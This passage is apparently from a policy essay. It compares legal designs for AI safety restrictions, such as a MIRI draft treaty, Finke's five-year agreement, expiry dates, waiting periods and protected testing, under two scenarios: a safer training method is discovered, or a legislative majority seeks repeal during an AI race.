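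Suppose a safeguard takes effect in 2027, and in 2032 researchers find a way to build AI systems whose goals people can check. The method would in fact make AI safer, but to confirm that it works, the researchers need a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations, which the safeguard forbids.

A ban like the one in the Statement would allow the run if the resulting system fell short of superintelligence. If the method could be tested only on a superintelligent system, scientists might never get the evidence they needed to reach a consensus.

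The MIRI draft lets the technical body authorise larger runs for safety evaluations and other activities that its director considers safe. The researchers could therefore get an exemption within months, but either the United States or China could veto it. The draft's restrictions on research might also have prevented them from discovering the method. According to MIRI's *Summary*, these restrictions cover training methods for general-purpose systems that would greatly increase their abilities or reduce the computing power they need. A safer method could easily do one of these too.

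Under Finke's proposal, the first five years end in 2032. The member countries could then adopt conditions that allowed the run, or wait up to two more years under an extension. If the discovery had come in 2029, the researchers might have had to wait three years just to reach that point.

A licence that expired in 2032 would give legislators an immediate chance to rewrite it. A two-year waiting period would delay the run until 2034 if it applied to amendments as well as repeal. Automatic triggers would help only if their drafters had anticipated such a method. A trigger based on ability might make the rules stricter as the method improved, though legislators could correct this with an ordinary vote. If the constitution protected only the duty to test, the office could examine small versions of the system, and 51 members could then raise the limit.

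### If a majority wants repeal during a race

Now suppose there is no safer method in 2032. A rival is about to overtake the country, and 55 of the 100 legislators want to remove the safeguard immediately, although the country still needs it.

The Statement's conditions would constrain a government only if an independent body judged whether they had been met. Public support might be easy to find in the middle of an AI race, so the main constraint would have to be scientific consensus, but a government that could appoint the scientists could probably produce that too.

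The MIRI draft would give other countries a year to respond to a withdrawal, and the departing country would have to give up the chips it wanted for the race. That is a strong deterrent if the others can enforce it. If the United States and China both wanted to race, they could agree to raise the limits.

Finke's proposal gives much less protection. The government could leave the agreement in four months, which is hardly enough time for the panic to pass or for voters to elect a new government. The government could also refuse to extend the agreement when the first term ends in 2032.

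If the safeguard expired in 2032, the 55 members could end it by doing nothing. A waiting period would save the safeguard if the race ended before the second vote. Triggers wouldn't stop the members. A protected duty to test wouldn't stop them from raising the limits either, but the office would keep publishing its findings, which might help a later majority restore the limits sooner.

| Design | Who decides on the exit | Safer method in 2032 | Race in 2032 |
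|---|---|---|---|
| Ban until consensus and public support | Nobody named | Allowed below superintelligence; otherwise scientists may lack evidence | Holds only if the judges are independent |
| MIRI draft | The United States and China, each with a veto | Exemption possible within months | Strong against one country, useless if both want to race |
| Finke's five-year agreement | Member countries, after proposals from a new body | Possible at once or after a two-year extension | Four months' notice, or refusal to extend |
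| Expiry date | The majority at renewal | Legislators can rewrite the law | Safeguard lapses |
| Waiting period or repeated votes | The majority, after a delay | Two-year delay if amendments also have to wait | Holds only if the race is short |
| Automatic triggers | Whoever measures the trigger, unless 51 members overrule it | Usually needs an ordinary amendment | 51 votes remove the safeguard |
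| Protected testing, ordinary limits | 51 members, using the office's results | Legislators can raise the limit after tests | Limits fall but testing continues |

The figures from the earlier examples give a rough idea of how much delay is worth accepting. Keeping the safer method out added 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction each year, and a wrongful repeal added 4 points in total. A two-year wait therefore adds 0.4 points if there is a safer method. If a repeal is as likely to be wrongful as to let in a safer method, the wait is worthwhile when the race has more than a 10 per cent chance of ending before the second vote. A supermajority rule that kept the method out for ten years would add 2 points, so it would have to stop more than half of the wrongful repeals to be worthwhile.

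Lawmakers could reduce the losses from waiting by letting the testing office exempt safer methods. But a government in a race would have a strong incentive to describe its own new model as a safer method. Under the MIRI draft, it would need its rival's consent to the exemption, and the rival would probably examine the claim closely. A domestic testing office would have no rival checking its decisions, so its independence would depend heavily on whether the government could dismiss an official who refused an exemption.
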